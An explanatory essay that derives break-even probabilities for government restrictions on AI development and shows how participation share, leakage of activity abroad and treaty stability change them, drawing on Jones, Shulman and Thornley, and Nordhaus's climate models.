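# The Break-Even Probability of AI Catastrophe: How Participation, Leakage and Cheating Change It

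## What a break-even probability is and how to calculate one

A break-even probability is the chance of a bad event at which the cost of a precaution equals the average loss it prevents. The precaution is worth its cost only if the true chance is higher. Analysts use break-even calculations when they can roughly estimate the cost of acting and the damage, but can't reliably estimate how likely the damage is. They solve for the probability at which acting breaks even, then ask whether the real probability is plausibly higher.

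This method suits catastrophes caused by advanced AI because nobody knows how likely they are. Some researchers fear that AI could kill billions of people, either because someone uses it to design a weapon such as an engineered virus or because people lose control of the systems. Proposed restrictions include caps on the computing power used to train new systems, licences for developers, and a pause. All of them would delay AI's benefits along with its dangers. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley collect some estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% before 2070. The median respondent in a survey of machine learning researchers said 5%, though in an earlier survey such researchers gave answers that shifted implausibly with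 small changes in the wording. No historical frequency exists to check these estimates against. But a government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, which depends on things that are somewhat easier to estimate.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a government is weighing a restriction on AI development. Let P be the chance that an AI catastrophe happens over some period if the government does nothing, and let L be the government's loss in dollars if it happens. Doing nothing then costs the government P × L on average.

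The restriction has a cost, C, which is everything the deciding party gives up if the restriction runs its full course, such as the extra income that better AI would have brought. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fraction r, the full effect. An r of 0.4 means that the restriction removes 40% of the risk if everyone joins, no activity relocates and nobody cheats. The chance that remains is P × (1 − r), so acting costs, on average:

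C + P × (1 − r) × L

The restriction pays when this sum is smaller than P × L. Subtracting P × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves C < P × r × L, and dividing by r × L gives the threshold:

P0 = C / (r × L)

P0, the base threshold, is the break-even probability when participation is universal, leak-free and honest. It doubles if the cost doubles or if the restriction works half as well.

Real agreements fall short of that ideal, and two factors correct for it. The cost factor, K, is the fraction of C that the deciding party actually pays. The risk factor, R, is the fraction of the full effect r that the agreement actually achieves. Putting K × C in place of C, and R × r in place of r, gives the general break-even probability:

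P* = (K × C) / (R × r × L) = P0 × K / R

If an agreement delivers half the protection at half the cost, R and K both halve and the threshold P* stays the same. P* rises if protection shrinks by a larger proportion than cost. If R falls to zero, or below zero because the restriction drives dangerous work to places that handle it worse, no probability of catastrophe justifies the restriction. The same is true if P* is above 100%.

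### An example per resident

Suppose the restriction costs one resident of a rich country $20,000 in total, the catastrophe would kill them, the loss L is $10 million, and r is 0.4. Then r × L is $4 million, and P0 is $20,000 / $4 million, or 0.5%. The $20,000 and the 0.4 are illustrative and do not come from any study. US GDP per head is around $86,000, according to Dave Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school, so $20,000 is about 23% of one year's output per head, or 2.3% a year over ten years.

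The table checks the threshold by working out both sides at three different probabilities.

| Chance of catastrophe without the restriction | Expected loss without it | Cost plus remaining expected loss with it | Net result per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $20,000 + $12,000 = $32,000 | $12,000 worse off |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $20,000 + $30,000 = $50,000 | Even |
| 2% | $200,000 | $20,000 + $120,000 = $140,000 | $60,000 better off |

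The probability and the effect must cover the same period. A 10% risk over a century, at a constant rate, is about 1.05% per decade, so a restriction that protects people for ten years must be compared with the 1.05% figure. A constant rate is doubtful, though. Shulman and Thornley note that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, while fast progress since Ord published his estimate in 2020 suggests an earlier one.

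The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, a standard tool of government cost-benefit analysis that summarises what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists estimate these payments by surveying people or by observing how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence, and European ones on surveys. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and that two other federal agencies used about $12 million. The $10 million is therefore slightly low by official standards.

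Applying a road-safety figure to the end of the world is a bigger step, because willingness to pay may not be proportional to risk. The American judge Richard Posner thought it was not, and guessed that people might ask for no compensation for tiny risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth, rejects adjusting for this, arguing that a life is worth the same whatever the odds of losing it. Proportionality also fails for large risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million, which few people could pay. The example falls between these extremes. At the threshold, the resident pays $20,000 to remove 0.2 percentage points of risk. That is twenty times the 1-in-10,000 difference that the wage studies typically measure, or two such differences a year if the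 payments run over a decade.

### What economists have calculated

The best-known attempt to put AI risk into these terms is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The value of a statistical life also suggests that heavy spending is justified. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head, or roughly 5% of GDP a year over two decades.

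The COVID comparison also works as a break-even calculation, though Jones does not present it as one. At today's GDP per head, 4% is about $3,400, while avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000. The country's precautions therefore had to remove only around 11% of the risk to be worth their cost. Jones's argument does not depend on whether they did, or on whether 4% was the right amount. His point is that a rich country has already given up about 4% of GDP to avoid a 0.3% risk of death.

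Both calculations show what removing the whole risk would be worth, and so they say nothing about how well the money would work. Jones therefore builds a model in which society chooses how much of its current income, x, to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The risk that remains is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people each spending x, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The exponential term gives diminishing returns. In the baseline calibration, Jones sets δ0 at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years. He values a life at 180 times a year's consumption, or about 120 times for the years a 40-year-old has left when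 the danger arrives. People discount the future by about 1% a year, and each extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

Jones is unsure of most of these inputs, so he draws them at random ten million times: the initial risk between 0 and 2%, the removable share between 0 and 100%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and so on. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the initial risk ranges up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%.

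The zeros are the runs in which the drawn risk lies below break-even. In Jones's approximation, the first dollar is worth spending if the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the removable risk, exceeds one. This product is 3 in his baseline and is proportional to the initial risk, so it would fall to one at an initial risk of about 0.33%. The figure follows from his inputs, though he does not report it. It is close to the 0.5% in the example above, but that is the threshold for accepting a restriction at one fixed price. Jones's is the threshold for starting to spend on mitigation, in whatever amount is best.

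The loss from restricting AI depends heavily on what AI would otherwise have delivered, as an earlier model by Jones, from 2024, illustrates. In it, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and Jones asks how large a chance society should accept. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, as many economists assume, the answer drops to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and lose everything if they die. The acceptable risk rises back to around 25% if AI would also halve death rates, since more people would then die if AI were delayed. These are break-even probabilities in which C is the entire benefit AI would bring, and they range from 2% or less to 33% depending on assumptions about human preferences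 and medicine.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a higher willingness to pay than Jones's 2025 model. It compares a world with risky AI to one in which society gives up a fraction of its consumption every year, forever, to make AI's benefits certain. Even at a risk of about 1%, the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption a year. That spending removes the danger completely (r = 1), while spending in Jones's baseline can remove at most half of it.

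### Whether future generations have to count

Many arguments for reducing extinction risk rest on how many people might live in the future. Counting them makes L so large that the break-even probability almost vanishes. *The Black Hole Case* values six billion lives at $5 million each, for a loss of $30,000 trillion. An alternative version of the calculation values each year of human life at $129,000 and multiplies by the population and by the number of years the Earth has left. If the Earth had a million years left, the loss would be about 26,000 times larger. A break-even probability of 0.5% would then fall to about one in five million, low enough for almost any restriction on any activity to pass.

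Shulman and Thornley regard this as a defect in the argument. A government that followed it would impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what present citizens would pay for their own safety, already justifies far more spending than governments now undertake. To support this, they consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save at least 181,500 lives on average among 330 million Americans. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting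 that at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans who are already alive.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, which they defend by calling it a low bar. If each 0.1 points removed is worth $646 billion, the package would break even by removing only 0.062 points. That is about one thirtieth of the total risk from all three sources, which they put at about 1.85% per decade.

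A restriction on AI development is harder to justify than the package. The package, which includes safety research and better monitoring, costs about $1,200 per American, and perhaps $10 billion of the total goes to AI. The restriction in the example costs $20,000 per resident, about 17 times as much. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology would burden people alive today, who might miss out on better goods and cures. Their cautious valuation, which values a life at $7 million, assumes that the catastrophe kills five in nine people and discounts at 7% for ten years, also raises the break-even probability from 0.5% to 2.5%. The table shows this result and the effects of several changes made one at a time.

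| Change to the example | r × L | Base threshold P0 |
|---|---|---|
| None ($10 million, everyone dies, r = 0.4) | $4.0 million | 0.50% |
| Value of a life $16.5 million | $6.6 million | 0.30% |
| Value of a life $7 million | $2.8 million | 0.71% |
| Catastrophe kills five in nine | $2.2 million | 0.90% |
| $7 million, five in nine, and ten years' discounting at 7% | $0.8 million | 2.5% |
| r = 0.1 | $1.0 million | 2.0% |

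Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade, which is above the 0.5% threshold but well below the 2.5% threshold. Two people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about a restriction if one adopts all three cautious assumptions and the other adopts none.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied break-even analysis to AI safety research in its March 2026 study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a description on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study examines whether a large national research programme could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The method suits research spending because the size of the danger and the payoff from research are both unknown, and assuming a value for one shows what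 the other would have to be to justify the spending.

In October 2025, an earlier RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger took a similar approach to measures for preventing, containing and responding to AI incidents. RAND's summary says the aim was to find "what must be true" for the benefits of such measures to justify their costs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the incidents in that report range from millions of dollars in damage to billions or more. Losses of that size do little to justify a costly restriction. A $1 billion accident is about $3 per American, and even the certainty of a single $3 loss could not justify giving up $20,000 to prevent it. Jackson worries that frequent accidents could add up to a very large sum, but measures much cheaper than a restriction on development can reduce those losses. Justifying the $20,000 restriction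 requires the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large share of the population.

### National and world accounts

All of these calculations depend on whose costs and losses the analyst counts. In a national account, only one country's count. In a world account, everyone's do. Suppose that a country of 330 million people bears the whole cost of the example's restriction, $6.6 trillion, and that the restriction cuts the risk for all eight billion people on Earth. To keep the sum simple, value each life worldwide at an average of $2 million, an illustrative figure that reflects the lower incomes of most countries:

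- National account: $6.6 trillion / (0.4 × 330 million × $10 million) = 0.5%
- World account: $6.6 trillion / (0.4 × 8 billion × $2 million) = 0.1%

At a risk of 0.3%, the restriction is worthwhile for the world but not for the country alone. The gap narrows if people abroad also lose something, such as cheaper AI services, because the global calculation must include their costs too. Shulman and Thornley give a similar example of a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious figures value the benefit to Americans at $646 billion, so the measure would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a coalition of countries that split the bill.

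Sharing the cost requires an agreement, and three quantities describe how far an agreement falls short of the ideal. The participation share, s, is the members' share of the dangerous activity before the restriction starts. The leakage rate, λ, is the share of the restricted activity that reappears outside the restriction. The defection probability, d, is the chance that a member's cheating ends the agreement early. These quantities affect the break-even probability only through K and R. They don't change C, r or L, so the base threshold in the example stays at 0.5%. If an agreement costs residents 80% of the full cost and achieves half of the full effect, K / R is 1.6 and the break-even probability rises to 0.8%.

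## How the number of participants changes the cost and the risk removed

An agreement that covers only half of the world's dangerous AI development sounds like a worse bargain than one that covers all of it. On a world account, though, the two can have exactly the same break-even probability. If cost and risk reduction both grow in proportion to the participation share s, then K and R both equal s, and it cancels:

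P* = P0 × s / s = P0

Suppose that people everywhere give up the same fraction of their income as the rich-country resident who gives up $20,000, and that the value of a life is also proportional to income. If that value averages $2 million worldwide, the average person gives up $4,000 and the world gives up $32 trillion to reduce the risk of a $16,000 trillion loss. If everyone takes part, the restriction removes 40% of the risk, so the break-even probability is 32 / (0.4 × 16,000), or 0.5%. If half take part, members give up $16 trillion and the restriction removes 20% of the risk, so the break-even probability is 16 / (0.2 × 16,000), which is also 0.5%.

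The total gain is smaller when fewer participants join. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the universal agreement is worth $96 trillion after costs and the half-sized one $48 trillion. But someone who counts the whole world's interests has no reason to reject an agreement only because it is small.

The participation share, s, is the participants' share of dangerous activity, which can differ widely from their share of countries. In *The Climate Casino* (2013), the economist William Nordhaus ranks 167 countries by income and finds that the poorest 72 produce only 10% of carbon dioxide emissions. A climate treaty could therefore reach s = 0.9 without any of those 72 countries.

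The cancellation fails for a government that counts only the effects on its own country. It also fails if the risk is very high, if a single reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, or if members tighten their own restrictions to make up for outsiders.

### One country's account

A country that joins an agreement pays its own cost whether it has one partner or a hundred, so K = 1. The protection it gets still depends on how much of the world's dangerous activity the agreement covers, so R = s. The threshold becomes:

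P* = P0 / s

In the example, an agreement with s = 0.25 removes 10% of the risk. Each resident of a member country pays $20,000 for protection worth $1 million times the probability of catastrophe, so the break-even probability is 2%. It falls to 1% at s = 0.5 and 0.56% at s = 0.9. Raising s from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it more than twice as much as raising s from 0.5 to 0.9.

Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, about 1.05% per decade, is high enough to justify the example's restriction for a member if s is above 0.48.

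A government is better off with the agreement than without it if the chance of catastrophe is above P0 / s. That doesn't settle whether it should join, because the other members might go ahead with the agreement without it. Imagine ten equal countries, each with a tenth of the dangerous activity. One country's restraint removes only a tenth of the risk that the full agreement would, so if the other nine have already agreed, the tenth benefits from joining only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5% / 0.1, or 5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, every country prefers a universal agreement to none, but would like it even better if the other nine restricted themselves and it did not.

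### When the risk is high

Setting R equal to s means assuming that risk falls in proportion to the dangerous activity. This is accurate for small risks, but it overstates what a partial agreement achieves when risks are large, because stopping one dangerous project does not prevent a catastrophe that another would have caused anyway.

The catastrophe hazard handles this correctly. It is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is h per year for T years, the chance of getting through the whole period safely is e^(−hT). Writing H for the total hazard, hT, the risk over the period and the total hazard are related by:

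P = 1 − e^(−H), so H = −ln(1 − P)

If projects are dangerous independently of one another, their hazards add up. An agreement that stops a share s of them reduces the total hazard from H to (1 − s) × H.

If the risk is 80%, the total hazard is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. Removing half of the hazard leaves 0.805, so the remaining risk is 1 − e^(−0.805), or about 55%. The proportional rule would give 40%. With ten equally dangerous developers, the first to stop cuts the risk by 3.5 percentage points, from 80% to 76.5%, and the last cuts it by 14.9 points, to zero.

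The correction is negligible near the example's threshold, where halving the hazard behind a 0.5% risk leaves a risk of 0.2503% rather than 0.25%. It matters for restrictions so expensive that only a large risk could justify them. Suppose a restriction removes the whole hazard and breaks even at a 33% risk, as in one version of Jones's 2024 model, so its cost is 33% of the loss. If half of the world joins at half of the cost, the threshold for the world as a whole rises from 33% to about 37%.

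A half-sized agreement also stops being worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe rises above about 96%. At that level, removing half of the hazard still leaves an 80% risk, and the 16-point reduction is worth slightly less than the cost, which is 16.5% of the loss. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain therefore gain the least from a half-sized agreement and the most from completing it.

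### When any one developer is enough

Some dangers might not depend on how many people take the risk. Suppose that nobody knows whether a certain kind of AI system is lethal, but that if it is, anyone who builds one will cause the catastrophe. Suppose also that five projects are on course to build one, and that each independently has a chance s of falling under the agreement. The agreement works only if it covers all five, and the chance of that is:

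R = s^5

The number five is illustrative. For a single country, where K = 1, the threshold is 0.5% / 0.031, or 16%, at s = 0.5 and 0.85% at s = 0.9. Below s = 0.35 the threshold exceeds 100%, so joining isn't justified at any probability of catastrophe. For the world as a whole, where a smaller agreement also costs less, the threshold is 8% at s = 0.5 and 0.76% at s = 0.9.

Whether this steep curve is realistic depends mostly on what people are uncertain about. Suppose ten developers together create a 2% chance of catastrophe. If each runs its own separate risk of about 0.2%, stopping five cuts the total to about 1%. But if the 2% is the chance that the technology itself is lethal, and all ten would build it, stopping five changes nothing. The steep curve also requires that the harm cross borders and that outsiders will develop the technology whatever members do. A published recipe for an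 engineered virus would meet these conditions, and a system that copies itself between computers might too. Economists call preventing this kind of harm a weakest-link problem. Eradicating smallpox was another, since a single country with the disease could have reinfected the rest.

The curve poorly describes dangers that only the most advanced developers can create. If those developers are years ahead of everyone else, an agreement that covers all of them stops the dangerous work until others catch up, even if the covered developers have only half of the world's computing power. Until then, R could be higher than s.

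### When members cut deeper to make up for outsiders

Members of a partial agreement could restrict themselves more severely so that the world still reaches its target. R would then stay at 1, but the cost would rise. Nordhaus calculated the increase for climate change using DICE, the model of the climate and the world economy behind his book *A Question of Balance* (2008).

In DICE, cutting a fraction μ of the world's emissions costs a × μ^θ as a fraction of world output, where a is a constant and θ is an exponent greater than one. Suppose that only countries with a share s of emissions and output take part. To cut world emissions by μ, they have to cut their own by μ / s, which costs them a × (μ / s)^θ as a fraction of their own output. Their output is a share s of the world's, so as a fraction of world output the cost is:

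s × a × (μ / s)^θ = a × μ^θ × s^(1 − θ)

Partial participation therefore multiplies the cost by s^(1 − θ). *dice_main.lst*, the code listing for the book version of the model, sets θ at 2.8 and multiplies the cost by participation to the power 1 − 2.8. If half of the world takes part, the cost is multiplied by 2^1.8, or about 3.5.

When fewer countries take part, the cost rises because each further cut is more expensive than the last. Nordhaus explains that reaching a target costs least when the last ton cut costs the same in every country. Under a partial agreement, outsiders leave cheap cuts unmade while members pay for expensive ones. In the first period, which covers the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions), the code sets participation at about 25%. This makes the cost multiplier almost 12, but it applies to a cut of only 0.5% of emissions.

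As participation falls, each member's cost rises faster than the world's. At s = 0.5, each member cuts twice as deeply, which costs it about seven times as much (2^2.8) as under a universal agreement. In the example, the threshold becomes 1.7% on a world account and 3.5% on one country's account. If members accepted less protection, the thresholds would be 0.5% and 1%. Cutting deeper is still the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is above about 6%, because it removes another 20% of the risk for about $119,000 more per resident of a member country.

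The table compares the break-even probabilities in the example, using the base threshold of 0.5%.

| Participation share s | World account, cost and protection proportional to s | One country's account, protection proportional to s | One country's account, any one developer is enough | One country's account, members make up for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 2% | Never worthwhile | 24% |
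| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.56% | 0.85% | 0.67% |

The exponent comes from the cost of cutting carbon dioxide, and AI restrictions could have a different one. It varies even between climate models. The code for a later version of the model, DICE-2016R, published by the software company GAMS, has no participation term, but its exponent of 2.6 would make half participation 3.0 times as expensive. A simpler model in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) has an exponent of 2, which would make it twice as expensive. Some rise in cost seems likely for AI too, because a company that loses a tenth of its computing power can drop its least promising experiments, while one that loses nine tenths has to drop some of its best.

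Nordhaus's multiplier applies to AI if the risk depends on the world's total computing power for AI development, just as climate damage depends on total carbon dioxide emissions, wherever they come from. Members can then make up for outsiders by using less computing power. They can't cut more than they use, so a 40% cut in the world's total requires their share, s, to be at least 0.4.

It does not carry over to a line that nobody may cross, such as a ban on training any system above a certain size. Members who obey the ban already train no such systems, so they can't cut back further to compensate for an outsider who trains one. Nordhaus draws a similar distinction in *To Tax or Not to Tax* (2007) between problems such as overfishing and climate change, where governments have to weigh costs against benefits to decide how much to do, and problems such as smallpox and nuclear explosions, where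 most people agree that the right number is zero. The risk that remains under such a ban depends on how many outsiders cross the line and how dangerous each crossing is. R then follows s if each crossing carries its own small risk, and something like s^5 if one crossing is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Members may be unwilling to make up for outsiders even when they could. The original Kyoto Protocol covered 65% of the world's 1990 emissions. By 2002 its coverage had fallen to 32%, because the United States had withdrawn and emissions were growing quickly in developing countries, which had no limits. Holding the world to the original target would have raised the cost multiplier from about 2.2 to about 7.8, and the remaining members did not try. Nordhaus estimated that the American withdrawal would lower the 2010 carbon price from $41 to $18 per ton, because the remaining members needed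 smaller cuts. He also estimated that the treaty as it then operated would leave world emissions only 1.5% below what they would have been without it. K and R therefore both fell.

A participation share can also go out of date quickly. Growth in countries outside Kyoto reduced its coverage without any member leaving. In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (2011), Nordhaus expected strict enforcement mainly in the countries and industries in the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which produced about 8% of the world's emissions.

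### How much participation countries will accept

If high participation lowers the threshold so much, it matters whether countries will join a treaty. No world government can force them to, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, calls such treaties self-enforcing. He concluded that they tend to have few members when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

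*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) describes an example from Barrett's 2003 book in which each country either makes a fixed cut or does nothing. The example closely fits the ten equal countries. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2%. One country's restraint removes a tenth of the risk that the full agreement would, which is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 2% × $10 million, or $8,000, to each resident of every country. It costs each of its own residents $20,000. A country acting alone therefore loses $12,000 per resident, and two acting together each lose $4,000 per resident. Three acting together each gain $4,000 per resident, because each resident gets $24,000 of protection for $20,000.

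The agreement also stops growing at three countries. If one of them left, the other two would give up, since two are not enough to break even, and the one that left would lose its net gain of $4,000 per resident. A fourth country would pay $20,000 per resident for another $8,000 of protection, so it stays out. Residents of the seven countries outside the agreement gain $24,000 each at no cost. If all ten had joined, everyone would have gained $60,000.

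In this example, the stable agreement is the smallest one that is worthwhile for its members. Participation falls until the threshold P0 / s is just below the actual chance of catastrophe, so members gain very little. The agreement shrinks as the risk grows, with nine countries joining at a 0.6% risk, three at 2% and two at 4%. Above 5%, each country restricts AI on its own and no agreement is needed.

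Other assumptions give similar results. Karp and Simon prove that a stable agreement has at most three members if every country would make at least a small cut on its own, benefits are proportional to total cuts, and the cost of each additional cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. Nordhaus finds the same when costs rise with the square of the cut. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth without cooperation.

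An agreement with few members can still cover a lot of activity. In Nordhaus's analysis, countries of different sizes also form pairs, the largest with the second largest and so on. If two countries did 80% of the world's dangerous AI development, the break-even probability of an agreement between them would be 0.63% for either country.

Karp and Simon also show that the limit of three members depends on how the cost of additional cuts changes. When a country joins, the existing members cut more because they now take its benefits into account. The newcomer weighs these extra cuts against the cost of its own. If the cost of additional cuts levels off, as it can when countries switch from one technology to another, the existing members respond strongly, and a stable agreement can be any size. Nobody knows whether the cost of restricting AI has this shape.

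Incentives are different again if any one developer could cause the catastrophe. With R = s^5 and a 2% risk, the first country to join removes almost none of the risk. The tenth adds 41% of the full effect, which is worth about $33,000 to each of its residents, so it gains by joining. The ninth also gains, by about $1,000 per resident, but the eighth does not. An agreement that reaches eight members therefore grows to ten, and a smaller one loses its members. Most partial agreements remove little of this risk, but a complete one is easier to sustain.

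### Payments and penalties

Rewards can draw in more members. Fabio Sferra and Massimo Tavoni, in *Endogenous Participation in a Partial Climate Agreement with Open Entry* (2013), model a core group of countries that commit to deep emissions cuts whatever others do. Outsiders may join at any time if they accept a minimum target, and can then earn money by selling spare emissions permits to the group. The scheme limits warming to between 2°C and 3°C, depending on which countries are in the core group, and works best if the entry requirement is about 40–50% of cumulative abatement. But Sferra and Tavoni assume that the core group exists, and acknowledge that its commitment makes little sense in standard economics.

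Loose entry requirements can also backfire. *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (Cai, Malik and Shin, 2025) models a worldwide permit market among 12 regions under the targets countries have already announced. In the model, trading raises total emissions because regions with tight limits buy surplus permits from regions with generous ones. A market in permits for AI computing power could have the same problem.

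Nordhaus prefers penalties and leaves payments out of his proposal because he thinks payments make agreements unstable. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose a division of 110, 110 and 80 instead. For any division, two regions can propose another that gives them both more. Barrett's review of existing treaties found very few that led countries to do significantly more than they would have done anyway. The ones that did included penalties outside the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions.

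*Climate Clubs* models a climate agreement whose members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Small tariffs hurt the country that pays them and benefit the one that charges them, so members have a reason to impose them. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions that each choose whether to join, under four target carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At target prices of $12.50 and $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Cutting emissions that much was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay moderate tariffs, and the average carbon price was then lower than with a $50 target.

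In a simulation where all other high-income countries have joined at $25 per ton, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining if there is no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

These results depend on favourable assumptions, including that non-members do not retaliate with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus acknowledges that the scheme would require changes to international trade law.

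A more expensive restriction also needs a larger penalty for staying out, and the example's restriction is expensive. If nine of the ten equal countries have joined and the risk is 2%, the last one saves $20,000 per resident by staying out and loses $8,000 of protection. The penalty would have to exceed the $12,000 difference, or $1,200 a year over ten years. In Nordhaus's model, a 2% tariff from every other region costs the United States $10 billion a year at 2011 prices, or about $30 per resident. Tariffs on that scale could hold together an agreement on cheap measures, but the example's restriction would need a penalty about forty times as large. A higher risk would reduce the penalty needed. At a 4% risk, the last country would gain only $4,000 per resident by staying out, or $400 a year.

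## How relocation of the restricted activity changes the threshold

When the members of an agreement cut back, activity outside it can grow. Customers switch to foreign suppliers, investors build data centres in countries without limits, and researchers follow the work. Members then get less protection for the same sacrifice. Climate economists call this leakage, since a carbon price in one country can drive a steel mill's emissions abroad without reducing them. They measure it as a ratio, which Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, use to compare 25 studies:

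λ = rise outside / cut inside

If Europe cut its emissions by 100 million tons and other regions emitted 20 million tons more as a result, λ would be 0.2. Leakage includes only increases caused by the restriction, not growth that would have happened anyway.

An AI project may become more or less dangerous when it moves, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The relocation danger, ω, is the risk per unit of activity after it moves, divided by the risk per unit before. Nobody has measured ω, but it exceeds 1 if the work goes to developers with weaker security, fewer safety researchers or no outside inspectors. It is below 1 if the work goes to companies that lag years behind, or that have worse chips and accomplish less.

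Without leakage, an agreement removes r × s of the risk. If a fraction λ of the restricted activity reappears outside, and each unit is ω times as dangerous as before, relocation puts back r × s × λω. The agreement therefore removes:

r × s − r × s × λω = r × s × (1 − λω)

Dividing by the full effect, r, gives the risk factor:

R = s × (1 − λω)

Branger and Quirion's ratio measures tons of emissions, so it already allows for factories abroad being dirtier. It corresponds to the product λω in the AI version, where λ measures activity and ω measures danger.

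### One country's account with leakage

A member country pays its full cost whether or not the work moves, so K is 1 and the threshold is P0 / (s × (1 − λω)). In the running example, if half of the dangerous activity is inside the agreement and relocated work is as dangerous as before (ω = 1), the break-even probability is 1% without leakage. It rises to 1.25% if λ is 0.2, to 2.5% if λ is 0.6 and to 10% if λ is 0.9.

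The threshold rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Raising λ from zero to 0.2 adds a quarter of a percentage point, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five points. A rough estimate of leakage is good enough if the true figure is low, but if it is high, a small error can reverse the conclusion about whether the restriction is worthwhile.

The formula also gives the most leakage a member can tolerate. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the half-sized agreement is worth joining as long as λω is below 0.5. At Toby Ord's estimate of about 1.05% per decade, λω has to be below about 0.05.

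The agreement removes no risk when λω is 1, and it adds risk when λω is higher. Suppose that 60% of the restricted work moves and becomes 1.8 times as dangerous. Then λω is 1.08 and R is −0.04. A 2% chance of catastrophe rises to 2.032%, so each resident pays $20,000 for the restriction and loses another $3,200 on average from the extra risk. No probability of catastrophe justifies the restriction in this case, and a higher P increases the loss because the added risk is proportional to P.

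The reversal happens when ω exceeds 1 / λ. If a fifth of the activity moves, the part that moves has to become more than five times as dangerous. If 90% moves, it has to become more than about 1.11 times as dangerous.

Leakage raises the threshold more if any one developer could cause the catastrophe. With five projects that each have a 90% chance of being covered by the agreement, the threshold for one country is 0.85%. If each covered project also has a 20% chance of moving abroad and carrying on there, the chance that all five stop is (0.9 × 0.8)^5, or about 19%, and the threshold rises to 2.6%.

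A country may recover some of what it gives up by importing AI services from the places where the work went. If its residents recover half of the benefit of the relocated part this way, then at λ = 0.6 they bear only 70% of the cost, and the threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.75%. Banning these imports would raise the residents' cost again, but it might also reduce λ by giving foreign developers fewer customers.

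### Why leakage matters less to the world

On a world account, relocated work still benefits someone. If it is as productive as before, the world gives up only the part that does not reappear, so K is s × (1 − λ). The general formula becomes:

P* = P0 × (1 − λ) / (1 − λω)

If relocated work is also as dangerous as before, the two brackets are equal and the threshold stays at 0.5% no matter how much work relocates. With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, members give up $16 trillion and outsiders gain $9.6 trillion, for a net cost of $6.4 trillion. The agreement removes 8% of the risk of a $16,000 trillion loss, so the threshold is 6.4 / (0.08 × 16,000) = 0.5%.

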